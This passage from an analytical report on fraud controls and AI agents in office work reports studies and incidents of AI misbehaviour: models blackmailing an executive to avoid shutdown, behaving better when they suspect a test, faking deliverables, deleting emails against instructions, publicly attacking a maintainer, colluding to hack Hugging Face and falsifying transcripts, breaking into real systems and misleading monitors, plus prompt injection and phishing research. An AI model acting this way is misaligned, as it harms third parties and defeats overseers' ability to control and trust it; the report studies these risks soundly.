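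The labour explanation is probably right about elaborate frauds against large institutions, where months of preparation have kept the number of attempts low. But the flat losses from business email compromise suggest that making messages easier to write was not enough on its own to raise losses, at least up to 2025. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, expects AI to "turbocharge" such thefts soon. That forecast is about what attackers will do, so it is compatible with Segal's view that this theft did not need a model.

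### Call-backs, second approvals and delays

The simplest defence against a false change of bank account is to call the supplier back on a number already on file, much as the Washington State Auditor's Office advises. Using that number matters more than making a call, because a call arranged by fraudsters verifies nothing. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong doubted a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The employee then joined a video call the fraudsters had arranged, with deepfakes that looked and sounded like colleagues, and sent about $25 million.

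Fake calls don't require generated faces. DiMolfetta (2026), in *FBI disrupts intricate North Korean fake-call scheme tied to $400M in crypto*, reports that hackers used recordings of people their targets trusted. A recording can't answer an unexpected question. Such a question also defeated a convincing imitation of the voice of Ferrari's chief executive in 2024. Another Ferrari executive asked the caller which book the chief executive had recently recommended, and the caller hung up.

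The New York Fed asked Bangladesh Bank about some of the suspicious orders, but it sent its questions over Swift, which the thieves had taken over, and the weekend was beginning in Dhaka. When officials in Dhaka discovered the theft, it was the weekend in New York and they could not reach anyone there. Their request to stop the money arrived in the Philippines on a public holiday.

It is hard to know how often call-backs catch fraud, because a clerk who learns that the supplier has not changed banks has no loss to report. Computers can do part of the checking by comparing the name on a payment with the name on the account. British banks began doing this in 2020, and the European Union has required it for transfers in euros since October 2025. The comparison would catch the thief who has the pump money sent to a private account under another name, but it would probably not have caught Rimasauskas,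 whose company had the same name as the real supplier.

Dual approval, which requires a second employee to release a payment, protects against a thief with only one login and an honest employee who would otherwise act alone on a false email. It works less well when both employees rely on the same mistaken belief. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Three people approved the transaction, all wrongly believing that the software would keep the principal inside the bank, and Citibank sent the lenders nearly $900 million. Some returned their share, but others kept about $500 million until an appeal court ruled against them two years later. This was an accident, but a deceptive message can also lead every approver to share a mistaken belief.

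A delay gives people time to notice fraud. In April 2025 a city office in Oregon wired over $6 million to an account used by thieves. The FBI had asked the receiving bank to freeze that account the month before, after the Missouri theft, so the bank asked the Oregon bank whether the instructions were genuine, and the Oregon bank recalled the wire. If the thieves had used a new account, the city might well have lost the money. Britain now lets banks hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Businesses couldn't tolerate that delay on every payment, so the rule works only if the bank becomes suspicious.

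Freezing stolen money also depends on institutions that have little to gain from acting fast. In November 2025, thieves robbed the Korean exchange Upbit and moved some of the money to accounts at Binance. CryptoPotato's *Binance Criticized Over Limited Response to Upbit Hack* relays a Korean broadcaster's report that Binance froze only 17% of the amount police had asked for, about 15 hours after the request, because it wanted to verify the facts. Binance disputes that it was slow. If exchanges froze accounts without checking requests, a forged police request could lock up an innocent customer's money.

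### Unreported losses and insiders

The FBI can count only what people report. Companies may keep quiet to protect their reputation, and some never discover the theft. Segal points out that an engineer who ran malware during a job interview must admit to their employer that they were job hunting to report it, and he advises companies to promise in advance not to punish this. The totals also leave out harm that can't be measured in money, such as what a stalker does with an address obtained through a forged police request.

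Insiders are a larger gap. The Justice Department (2026) announced charges and arrests in October over schemes in which North Koreans used stolen identities to get remote computing jobs at American companies. The schemes affected more than 70 of these companies. Once hired, such workers have real accounts. The FBI has seen some of them use those accounts to steal data, but much of what they do is ordinary paid work, so a security system that looks for intruders has little to detect.

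Some insiders can commit fraud without a false identity. Rita Crundwell, the comptroller of Dixon, Illinois, a town of about 16,000 people, stole $53.7 million between 1990 and 2012. She opened a bank account in the city's name, wrote false invoices that appeared to come from the state, and paid the invoiced amounts into the account, which she was entitled to do as comptroller. The theft came to light because she took a long leave and the city clerk, who was covering for her, asked the bank for all the city's statements.

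For this reason, many banks make employees in sensitive jobs take two weeks' leave every year. An AI agent doesn't need leave, so a company that gives one the comptroller's accounts would have to arrange the interruption itself, for example by handing the agent's work to a person for two weeks and having the bank send that person the statements directly.

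## Experiments: how AI agents perform and misbehave in office work

An agent with the comptroller's accounts would also have to be able to do the comptroller's job. The four-step estimate assumes that an agent would complete every action within its reach. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving agents office work, in simulated companies or from real job briefs. In other experiments, they have measured how AI-written messages influence readers and observed what agents do with a company's email when someone threatens their goals.

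### Doing the work

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes an imitation software company with a chat system, shared files and colleagues played by a language model. The best of twelve models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the 175 tasks, at about $4 per task. Agents did worse at administration and finance than at programming, though most people would find programming harder. One agent asked a colleague whom it should meet next, got a name, and stopped without contacting that person. Another couldn't find the right person in the chat system, so it changed a different user's name to that person's. In a real company this would be a security incident, since employees rely on those names to know whom they are dealing with.

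These models are now far out of date, and results on single documents have improved greatly. OpenAI's test *GDPval* (2025) covers 44 occupations with tasks that take a professional seven hours on average, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field ranks the model's work against a professional's without knowing which is which. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%. Claude Opus 5.5 leads on a later version run by the firm Artificial Analysis, but that version rates models only against one another, so it doesn't measure how much better than people they have become.

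Models did worst on GDPval when the answer was plain text. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of plain-text comparisons and 48% of those involving slide presentations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). Attractive formatting may have helped the slides. If so, some of the models' success on GDPval comes from appearance, which matters little in a payment order.

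*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 whole projects that freelancers had already completed, with a median working time of 11.5 hours and a median price of $200. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's files as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November.

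Better equipment explains part of this rise. The first agents had an hour per project and few suitable programs. Those tested in July had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their drafts. But the three models tested in July still ranged from 6.3% to 15.8% with this same equipment, although Fable 5 also had three times the budget of the others. The models themselves probably account for much of the improvement.

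The index is a weak guide to institutional power, even if scores rise quickly. Most of its projects are visual, such as a 3D model of a ring or an animated advertisement, and work like this doesn't commit anyone to anything. The agents also used screenshots and a mouse as well as text, and Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required dealing with people.

Filling in forms is closer to what institutions act on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that can complete online forms and update customer records. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, and took roughly 40 minutes per task.

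Epoch AI tested models on eleven tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October, the leading models met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong (2026) tested newer models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Eleven tasks at one research group are a small sample, but agents had to find the background themselves, which GDPval supplies in the instructions.

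### Colleagues and approvals

In all these later tests, someone gives the agent a task and grades the result. *MiniCorp* (2026) criticises GDPval for this format, because each task stands alone, with no continuing firm and no changes in the world around it. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, November 2026) adds colleagues played by a language model, who have their own goals and authority. The agent starts a simulated workday knowing only its position and email address, with a folder of background material. These colleagues then send it work by email, chat and calendar. The test has 100 such days, set in 60 occupations. The technical work is deliberately easy, and the difficulty comes from knowing what the agent may decide, promise or reveal.

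On one of these days, the agent is a programming director at a television station. A network broadcast has displaced a local show, and an advertiser wants to know when its programme will air. Under the contract in the agent's files, nobody may offer the advertiser a new slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra worked through this day three times. Each time it rebuilt the schedule and told everyone who needed to know, but twice it offered the advertiser a slot before the manager had agreed. It later tried to withdraw one of those offers.

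Astra, the best of the eleven models, passed 84% of the days in at least one of three attempts but only 50% in all three. An employer cares more about the lower figure, since a real workday happens once. Across all the models, the pass rate depended heavily on what each check required.

| What the check tests | Number of checks | Average of all models | Three strongest configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
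| Work the agent can do alone | 238 | 92.8% | 96.1% |
| Dealing with other people's roles and needs | 254 | 76.3% | 89.2% |
| Keeping confidences and treating colleagues fairly | 74 | 61.3% | 74.1% |

Barres and colleagues also put 54 professionals through simulated workdays. Those without an AI assistant passed only 6.2% of their days in full, but they were new to the company and the clock ran at eight times normal speed, so comparing them with the agents is unfair to them. The average agent easily beat the professionals on technical checks and was about level with them on discretion. The researchers kept only days on which at least one of four models had failed, so the scores are lower than they would be on a random sample of office work.

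Scores varied about as widely in another simulated office. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of nine-hour workdays, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) describes a test that splits work among eleven agents in six departments, each with its own permissions. Some of the agents rule on requests for approval. The models had trouble passing on necessary background and committing to a decision.

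Simply multiplying the estimate by one of these success rates would be wrong, because many of the failures are also consequential actions, which matter to someone worried about harm. For example, Astra failed the test when it offered the slot too early, but in a real company the customer would still have received the offer.

### Emails that people click

Agents can also act through people by deceiving them, as fraudsters do. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI could write phishing emails, which trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password. Their software searched the internet for information about each of 101 volunteers and wrote a personal message. It found accurate and useful information in 88% of cases. Of the people who received its emails, 54% clicked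 the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. The click rate for a generic phishing email was 12%. Having a person edit the AI's emails raised their click rate only from 54% to 56%.

Each group had about 25 people, so these figures could easily be off by 15 percentage points or more. The gap between generic and personal emails is too large to be chance, but the groups were too small to show whether AI is slightly better or worse than an expert. The study's more important result is that the software did the research and writing that the experts had spent time on.

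Other measurements vary widely. Reuters worked with Heiding in 2025 to send chatbot-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. Hoxhunt, which sells anti-phishing training, reported that its AI's emails were 31% less effective than its human experts' in 2023 but 24% more effective by March 2025. Hoxhunt has a commercial interest in the threat, but it also emails far more people than a university can recruit.

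The subject of an email may matter more than who wrote it. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. Fewer than 2% clicked on a request to update a password, while about 31% clicked on a supposed holiday policy change. Trained employees did only 1.7 percentage points better than untrained ones. An agent that had read a company's mail could identify which subjects its staff were worried about that week.

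The hospital's figures cover only clicks, the first step of a fraud, before anyone has entered a password, approved anything or made a payment, so they can't replace the missing count of attempts in the fraud records.

### Changing people's minds

The persuasion trials are much larger, and most concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. A conversation changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a written message from the same model. The researchers trained and instructed one model to persuade as much as possible, and it had the strongest effect. It moved people who initially disagreed by about 26 points on a 100-point scale, though nearly 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate.

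When the researchers contacted some participants a month later, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. But in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people discuss with GPT-4 a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later. For many institutional purposes, an effect that lasts even a day would be enough, because a clerk only has to believe a false message until the payment has gone out.

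AI is not consistently more persuasive than human writers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with about 17,400 participants and found practically no difference on average. AI has done better in some conversations. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person tried to steer their answers by chat. Quiz takers earned a bonus for accuracy, and human persuaders earned one for succeeding. People followed Claude 67.5% of the time and the human persuaders 59.9%. When Claude argued for wrong answers, accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, about twice as much as when a person did.

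The quiz is the closest of these trials to office work, because the reader has to make a decision and loses money if it is wrong. Claude's advantage shrank as people answered more questions, which suggests that colleagues might adapt too. But in an office, people might also call someone to check or have heard about a similar trick earlier, and the quiz takers had neither safeguard.

### An executive with a secret

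In Anthropic's best-known experiment, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues put each model in charge of email at a fictional company, usually with the goal of advancing American competitiveness. The model read that an executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. that day and replace it with a system that had a different goal. Other emails revealed that Johnson was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Blackmail almost disappeared when the researchers removed both the planned replacement and the conflict over goals.

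Critics objected that the scenario was contrived, because the emails put the affair and the shutdown next to each other and the people who might have helped were unavailable. The researchers admitted most of this and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compared research on AI scheming to the attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when scientists relied too much on striking anecdotes and described animals in human terms. The criticism about anecdotes fits the blackmail study poorly, since the researchers ran the scenario many times on 16 models and included a comparison without the conflict. But the scenario was contrived, so the 96% rate doesn't measure how often an office agent would blackmail anyone.

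Models may also notice that a scene is artificial. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of runs in which it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded it was a test. Contrived scenes could therefore make models look safer than they are, as well as more dangerous.

The experiment shows how little access the threat required. The model had no authority over payments or personnel. It needed only permission to read other people's mail, where it found the secret, and permission to send messages, which let it use the secret as a threat. An employer that considers read access harmless overlooks this risk.

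Changing an AI agent's work environment can reduce misbehavior. In *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, Gomez (2025) tested ten models in a version of the blackmail scenario, and they resorted to blackmail in 38.7% of runs on average. The rate fell to 1.2% when the models had a channel for reporting concerns that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. Companies offer human employees similar channels for much the same reason. The measure is cheap, but a model with the goal of avoiding review would have no reason to use the channel.

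Newer models rarely resort to blackmail in this scenario. Anthropic's September 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 put its blackmail rate close to zero. But about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit included a remark by the model that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more in some cases. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the model recognising tests. The scenario has also been famous since mid-2025, which makes it a poor measure of current models.

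Audits that use more varied scenarios avoid some of that problem. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one model invents situations to test another, and tried it on 14 models. Some of the models reported their simulated employers for wrongdoing, even when the supposed offence was as harmless as putting sugar in sweets. An email to a regulator or journalist can start an investigation, and a company would struggle to stop one that began with its own agent's mistake.

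### Smaller trespasses

The simulated workdays of November 2026 offer better evidence about current models, because the scenarios don't tempt them to commit a crime. The misconduct is also more ordinary. When discretion was tested, agents most often failed by refusing to share a secret in words that revealed it. For example, if a manager asks whether a colleague is leaving, the reply "I can't discuss her departure" suggests that she is.

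Barres and colleagues also tested each model at a lower and a higher setting for how long it reasons before acting. With more reasoning, models failed to do something required 30% less often, but failed to hold back only 10% less often. More capable models did better on nearly everything, but general ability was a poor predictor of whether a model would keep information confidential. That last finding rests on only 36 checks, which were also the ones where human reviewers and the AI judge disagreed most.

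Asking another model to supervise may not help much. The researchers gave five models the records of completed workdays and asked whether the agent had handled the day well, without telling them what each day was meant to test. Four of the five objected to fewer than 40% of the days the agents had failed by the standard human reviewers had set. In the television example they approved both premature offers every time, and many of their explanations described the offer and defended it. For the last step of the estimate, a second model should count as a check only if somebody has told it exactly what to look for.

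The freelance projects included a plainer case of deception. The brief for one project required a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture made from it. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a different room. A client would have to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch. When the Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the humans did.

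### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An agent can also do harm on behalf of a stranger, who puts instructions in an email, a web page or an invoice in the hope that the agent will obey them as if they came from its employer. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way of telling them apart.

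*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which people made about 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All these models are now at least a year old, and their successors may do better.

Success rates for a single attempt understate the risk, because an attacker can easily try again. The security company Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with attacks already known to be strong. Attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every case had been equally vulnerable, a hundred attempts would have produced a success in more than 99% of them. Some cases therefore resist repeated attacks, which is encouraging, but an institution will not know in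 advance which ones. With a hundred attempts, attackers succeeded in about 88% of cases against GPT-5.1 and 92% against Gemini 3 Pro.

Results also depend on how hard the testers try. In January 2025, American government researchers reported that the best published attack on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked 11% of the time, while one they developed for that agent worked 81% of the time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they defeated most of them more than 90% of the time.

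Such an agent is especially exposed when it handles an accounts clerk's mailbox, since anyone can send an invoice. A false change of bank account has to fool a person, who may be busy but may also remember the supplier's voice, whereas a hidden instruction only has to work on the software. An attacker can test that instruction privately against the same model until it succeeds.

### What a simulated office leaves out

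In most of these tests, the agent starts with the accounts it needs. *AutoBuddy* (2026) is more realistic because it gives simulated employees access according to their job history, but the agent still starts with an employee's workspace. No agent in these simulated offices has to show a passport to a bank or approve a login on somebody else's phone. The tests' success rates therefore apply only to actions that have passed the third step of the estimate.

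The simulated colleagues may also be too easy to deal with. Barres et al. acknowledge that their simulated people may be more cooperative or patient than real ones. A real sales manager who finds that an agent has bypassed her will probably check its next ten emails and complain to its supervisor. But familiarity can help an agent. After six months of accurate invoices, a manager may start approving them without reading them, which a one-day test cannot measure.

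Misconduct in a simulation has no legal consequences, whereas a real advertiser might sue for the slot the station offered, and real blackmail could bring in the police. The agent itself would not go to prison, so the threat of punishment falls on the company that deployed it, which can respond by taking away the agent's accounts. Experiments that run the same model hundreds of times with the same permissions leave out that response, so they probably overstate how long a badly behaved agent would keep its access.

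Simulated time is too short in other ways. In the workday test, each of the agent's turns takes 30 simulated seconds and the record ends that evening. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) let six agents run competing coffee businesses for 90 simulated days, but the theft from Bangladesh Bank took about a year to prepare. An agent attempting a similar theft would have to keep its plan going through changes of staff, passwords and software, any of which might expose the plan. Long or widespread use also gives rare mistakes more chances to happen. If an agent made an unapproved promise on one workday in a hundred, 10,000 offices using it would send about 100 such promises a day.

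## Deployed agents: what access they have and how institutions respond

Companies rarely publish what they allow their agents to do, so nobody knows how many offices have an agent that can make promises to customers. Surveys give some idea of how much work people hand over to agents, and a few AI developers publish data on how often a person approves an agent's actions. Evidence about what agents can reach without permission comes mostly from accidents during testing.

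### Delegating work and delegating authority

In July 2026, Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos asked 1,106 employed American adults about ten common work tasks. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that 20% of respondents said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Ipsos recruits its panel by sampling home addresses, so these respondents represent the workforce much better than those in Anthropic's survey of its own users.

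The 20% includes anyone who has shifted even one task to AI, and most tasks have not shifted. The most common was analysing data, which 7.1% of respondents had shifted, followed by reading work documents at 5.7% and maintaining records at 5.3%. Respondents said they used 66% of AI outputs with minor edits or none, but only 6% with no edits. Most people therefore edit the text before using it, though they haven't necessarily checked the figures in it. These answers also don't show whether the AI could send, file or pay for anything itself.

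*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes 30 prominent agents. Six, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise, can start work when an email arrives or a database changes, and finish without a person taking part. Agents that operate a web browser tend to ask permission only for risky steps such as logging in or paying. For 21 of the 30, the index found no documented practice of telling people that they are dealing with an AI. The index relied on public documentation and did not test the agents, so it shows which features customers could switch on but not which ones they use.

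Surveys seem to conflict on how much access agents have to core systems. In October 2025, PYMNTS reported that 98% of business leaders were unwilling to let agents take actions in these systems. Three months later, *Only 16% of enterprises effectively govern AI agent access to core systems* (Çıtak, 2026) described a survey in which 71% of organisations used AI tools with access to them. Both could be true, because a tool may be able to read a customer's record without being able to change it. But executives may not know what their agents can do. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* reports that 68% of organisations in another survey couldn't clearly distinguish an agent's activity from an employee's. The last two surveys came from companies that sell access controls, so they had a reason to find a problem.

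### How often a person approves

Engineers who build agents describe fairly tight control, at least in 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people working on 86 agents in use or in trials and found that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. One system described in its interviews prepares insurance approval requests for clinicians. Control was stricter in corporate finance, where PYMNTS's *AI Agents in the Enterprise* (2025), based on telephone interviews with 60 companies, found that every fully automated action needed a person's approval.

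For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message, and had Claude classify them. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer.

The percentage of irreversible actions is low partly because it is measured per call. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where an agent may edit the same files hundreds of times in an afternoon. An agent that reads twenty records and then sends one letter would have an irreversible share of about 5%, even if sending the letter was the purpose of the job. People were involved in 67% of the calls for complex work, compared with 87% of those for the simplest work. Anthropic could not see whether somebody reviewed the results later, or whether some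 of the actions, such as cryptocurrency trades, were only simulated.

Human approval has largely disappeared for very small payments, such as those made over x402. Visa's totals up to April 2026, which exclude identified tests and sham trades, imply an average of about 14 cents a payment. Having a person approve each one would cost far more than that.

### What an approval is worth

The best evidence on whether approvals catch anything comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which used to ask permission before each command by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude presented.

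A 97% approval rate could be harmless if nearly all the commands were safe. To test whether people would refuse a dangerous one, the company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests, as testers got tired or used to clicking. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

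People refused only six commands that the software would have allowed, so the two checks together would have stopped 943, about half a percentage point more than the software alone. In the four-step estimate, a manual approval like this should count for much less than most institutions assume.

The testers were working in a practice environment and had nothing to lose, so the figure for an engineer protecting a live system is probably higher than 13.6%. Anthropic was also justifying a product change. In August 2026 it made the automated check the default for most Claude Code subscribers, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. The published tests cover only Claude Code. A command that deletes a database looks dangerous by itself, but an email offering an advertiser a new slot looks routine unless the checker knows that the sales manager hasn't agreed.

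When government agencies automate routine decisions, faulty letters can go out before anyone notices the errors. *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony to Congress, reports that the US Department of Veterans Affairs is exploring generative AI to take in and sort claims and make preliminary decisions. The department pays over $195 billion a year in disability compensation to 6.9 million veterans and their families. Its inspector general had already examined automated decisions on claims from the families of veterans whose deaths were linked to their service, and found legal or procedural problems in almost all the decisions and letters, especially in what they told the families. The faults came to light only through this audit, after the letters had gone out. Thomas does not say that the system used AI, and a missing paragraph in a letter is less serious than a wrong decision.

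### OpenClaw and agents that hire people

An employee's agent is supposed to get its access from an IT department, but a personal agent gets it from its owner. One example is OpenClaw, a free program that runs on the owner's computer and connects a language model to email, calendars, files and messaging apps. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it under another name in late 2025, and it became very popular in early 2026. Because it uses the owner's accounts, a bank or an employer may have no way to tell whether the owner or the agent wrote a message.

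In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It began deleting emails without her approval. She told it from her phone to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to her computer. She said the inbox was too long for the model's working memory, so the program had condensed the earlier conversation and lost her instruction. The approval rule existed only as a sentence in a chat, and nothing in the email account enforced it.

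The same month, an OpenClaw agent submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains it, rejected the code because the project wants human contributors who understand their changes. The agent then published a blog post attacking his motives. Its anonymous operator later said that nobody had told it to do so, a claim outsiders cannot verify. Shambaugh did not give in, but the episode shows that an agent can put public pressure on a person who rejects its work, with almost no effort.

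Other stories from those weeks were mostly publicity. Moltbook, a social network supposedly for agents alone, drew attention for posts in which agents discussed their human owners. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind its 1.5 million registered agents, and that people could pose as agents in posts. RentAHuman, a website launched in February, lets agents hire people for errands and other physical tasks. Reece Rogers of *Wired* signed up, earned nothing, and found that the jobs on offer were largely promotions for AI companies. The site advertised how many people had registered for work, but that number doesn't show how many agents have hired anyone.

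A shop in San Francisco is better evidence. In April 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in real businesses, put an agent called Luna in charge of the shop. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose staff, who then did the physical work. Andon Labs signed the lease and is the legal employer. An agent with money can therefore pay people to do some of the physical steps in the estimate, but Luna needed a company to hold the contracts, and it needed to speak as well as write.

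### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards turned down. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behavior together with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had worked out a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

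According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials, including some for the company's messaging system. They then gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose agents were responsible, reported no sign that they had tampered with its public models.

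The two investigations differ somewhat on motive. OpenAI identifies cheating, by looking up solutions online, as a main cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. They already had a way to produce the expected answers, but thought the scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained improperly. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack gained them nothing.

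METR's account better explains why agents that already had the answers kept going. Both investigations describe the attack as an attempt to pass a test, although OpenAI found that some agents had drifted from their own tasks to collecting access and credentials for the group. Several agents had noted that the attack was probably outside their instructions. One paused over this until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

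The records are imperfect evidence. METR had to use AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Some of the agents under investigation had also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsified passages.

Anthropic had similar accidents on a smaller scale. Its models were attempting exercises that involved breaking into a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but they did because of a configuration mistake.

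| Model | What it reached | What Anthropic concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | It disregarded strong evidence that the systems were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records | It knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
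| Internal research model | Entered accounts of unrelated organisations | It misread the evidence, but stopped once it realised its mistake |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Preliminary view: no worse than the others |

In July Anthropic reported three of these incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. That rate can't be applied to office agents, because the tested models had been told to attack something and lacked the safeguards of the public versions. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded instead that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the exercise.

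Isolation from the internet would have prevented these four incidents, but a model can also misuse access it is meant to have. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online in a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring software would have noticed. One monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to conclude that the systems were simulated. An agent's writing can therefore also mislead an automated reviewer that the agent isn't addressing.

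These incidents weaken the third step of the estimate, which counts what an agent can reach with the accounts it has. Agents in both companies' tests started with very few permissions and ended up with other people's credentials. A model that is good at breaking into systems can reach more than its initial accounts allow, though most office agents have neither the instructions nor the many hours of uninterrupted work that the agents in these tests had.

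### Who gives the order in Maven

Maven, an American military system built largely by the software company Palantir, combines images and other intelligence to help officers choose targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

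Officials quoted in the press blame old intelligence, warnings that nobody acted on, and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

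Pentagon policy requires that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't specify how long that judgment should take. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, though an officer could have had longer for each, since many people work in parallel and planners may have prepared targets months earlier. How much the officers could check for themselves remains in dispute. If the file on the school was out of date, an officer who read it carefully could still have approved the strike, just as the police in Alabama arrested Bennie Herring on a withdrawn warrant. To catch the error, someone would have needed a newer source and the time to consult it.

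### Caps on papers and videos of authors

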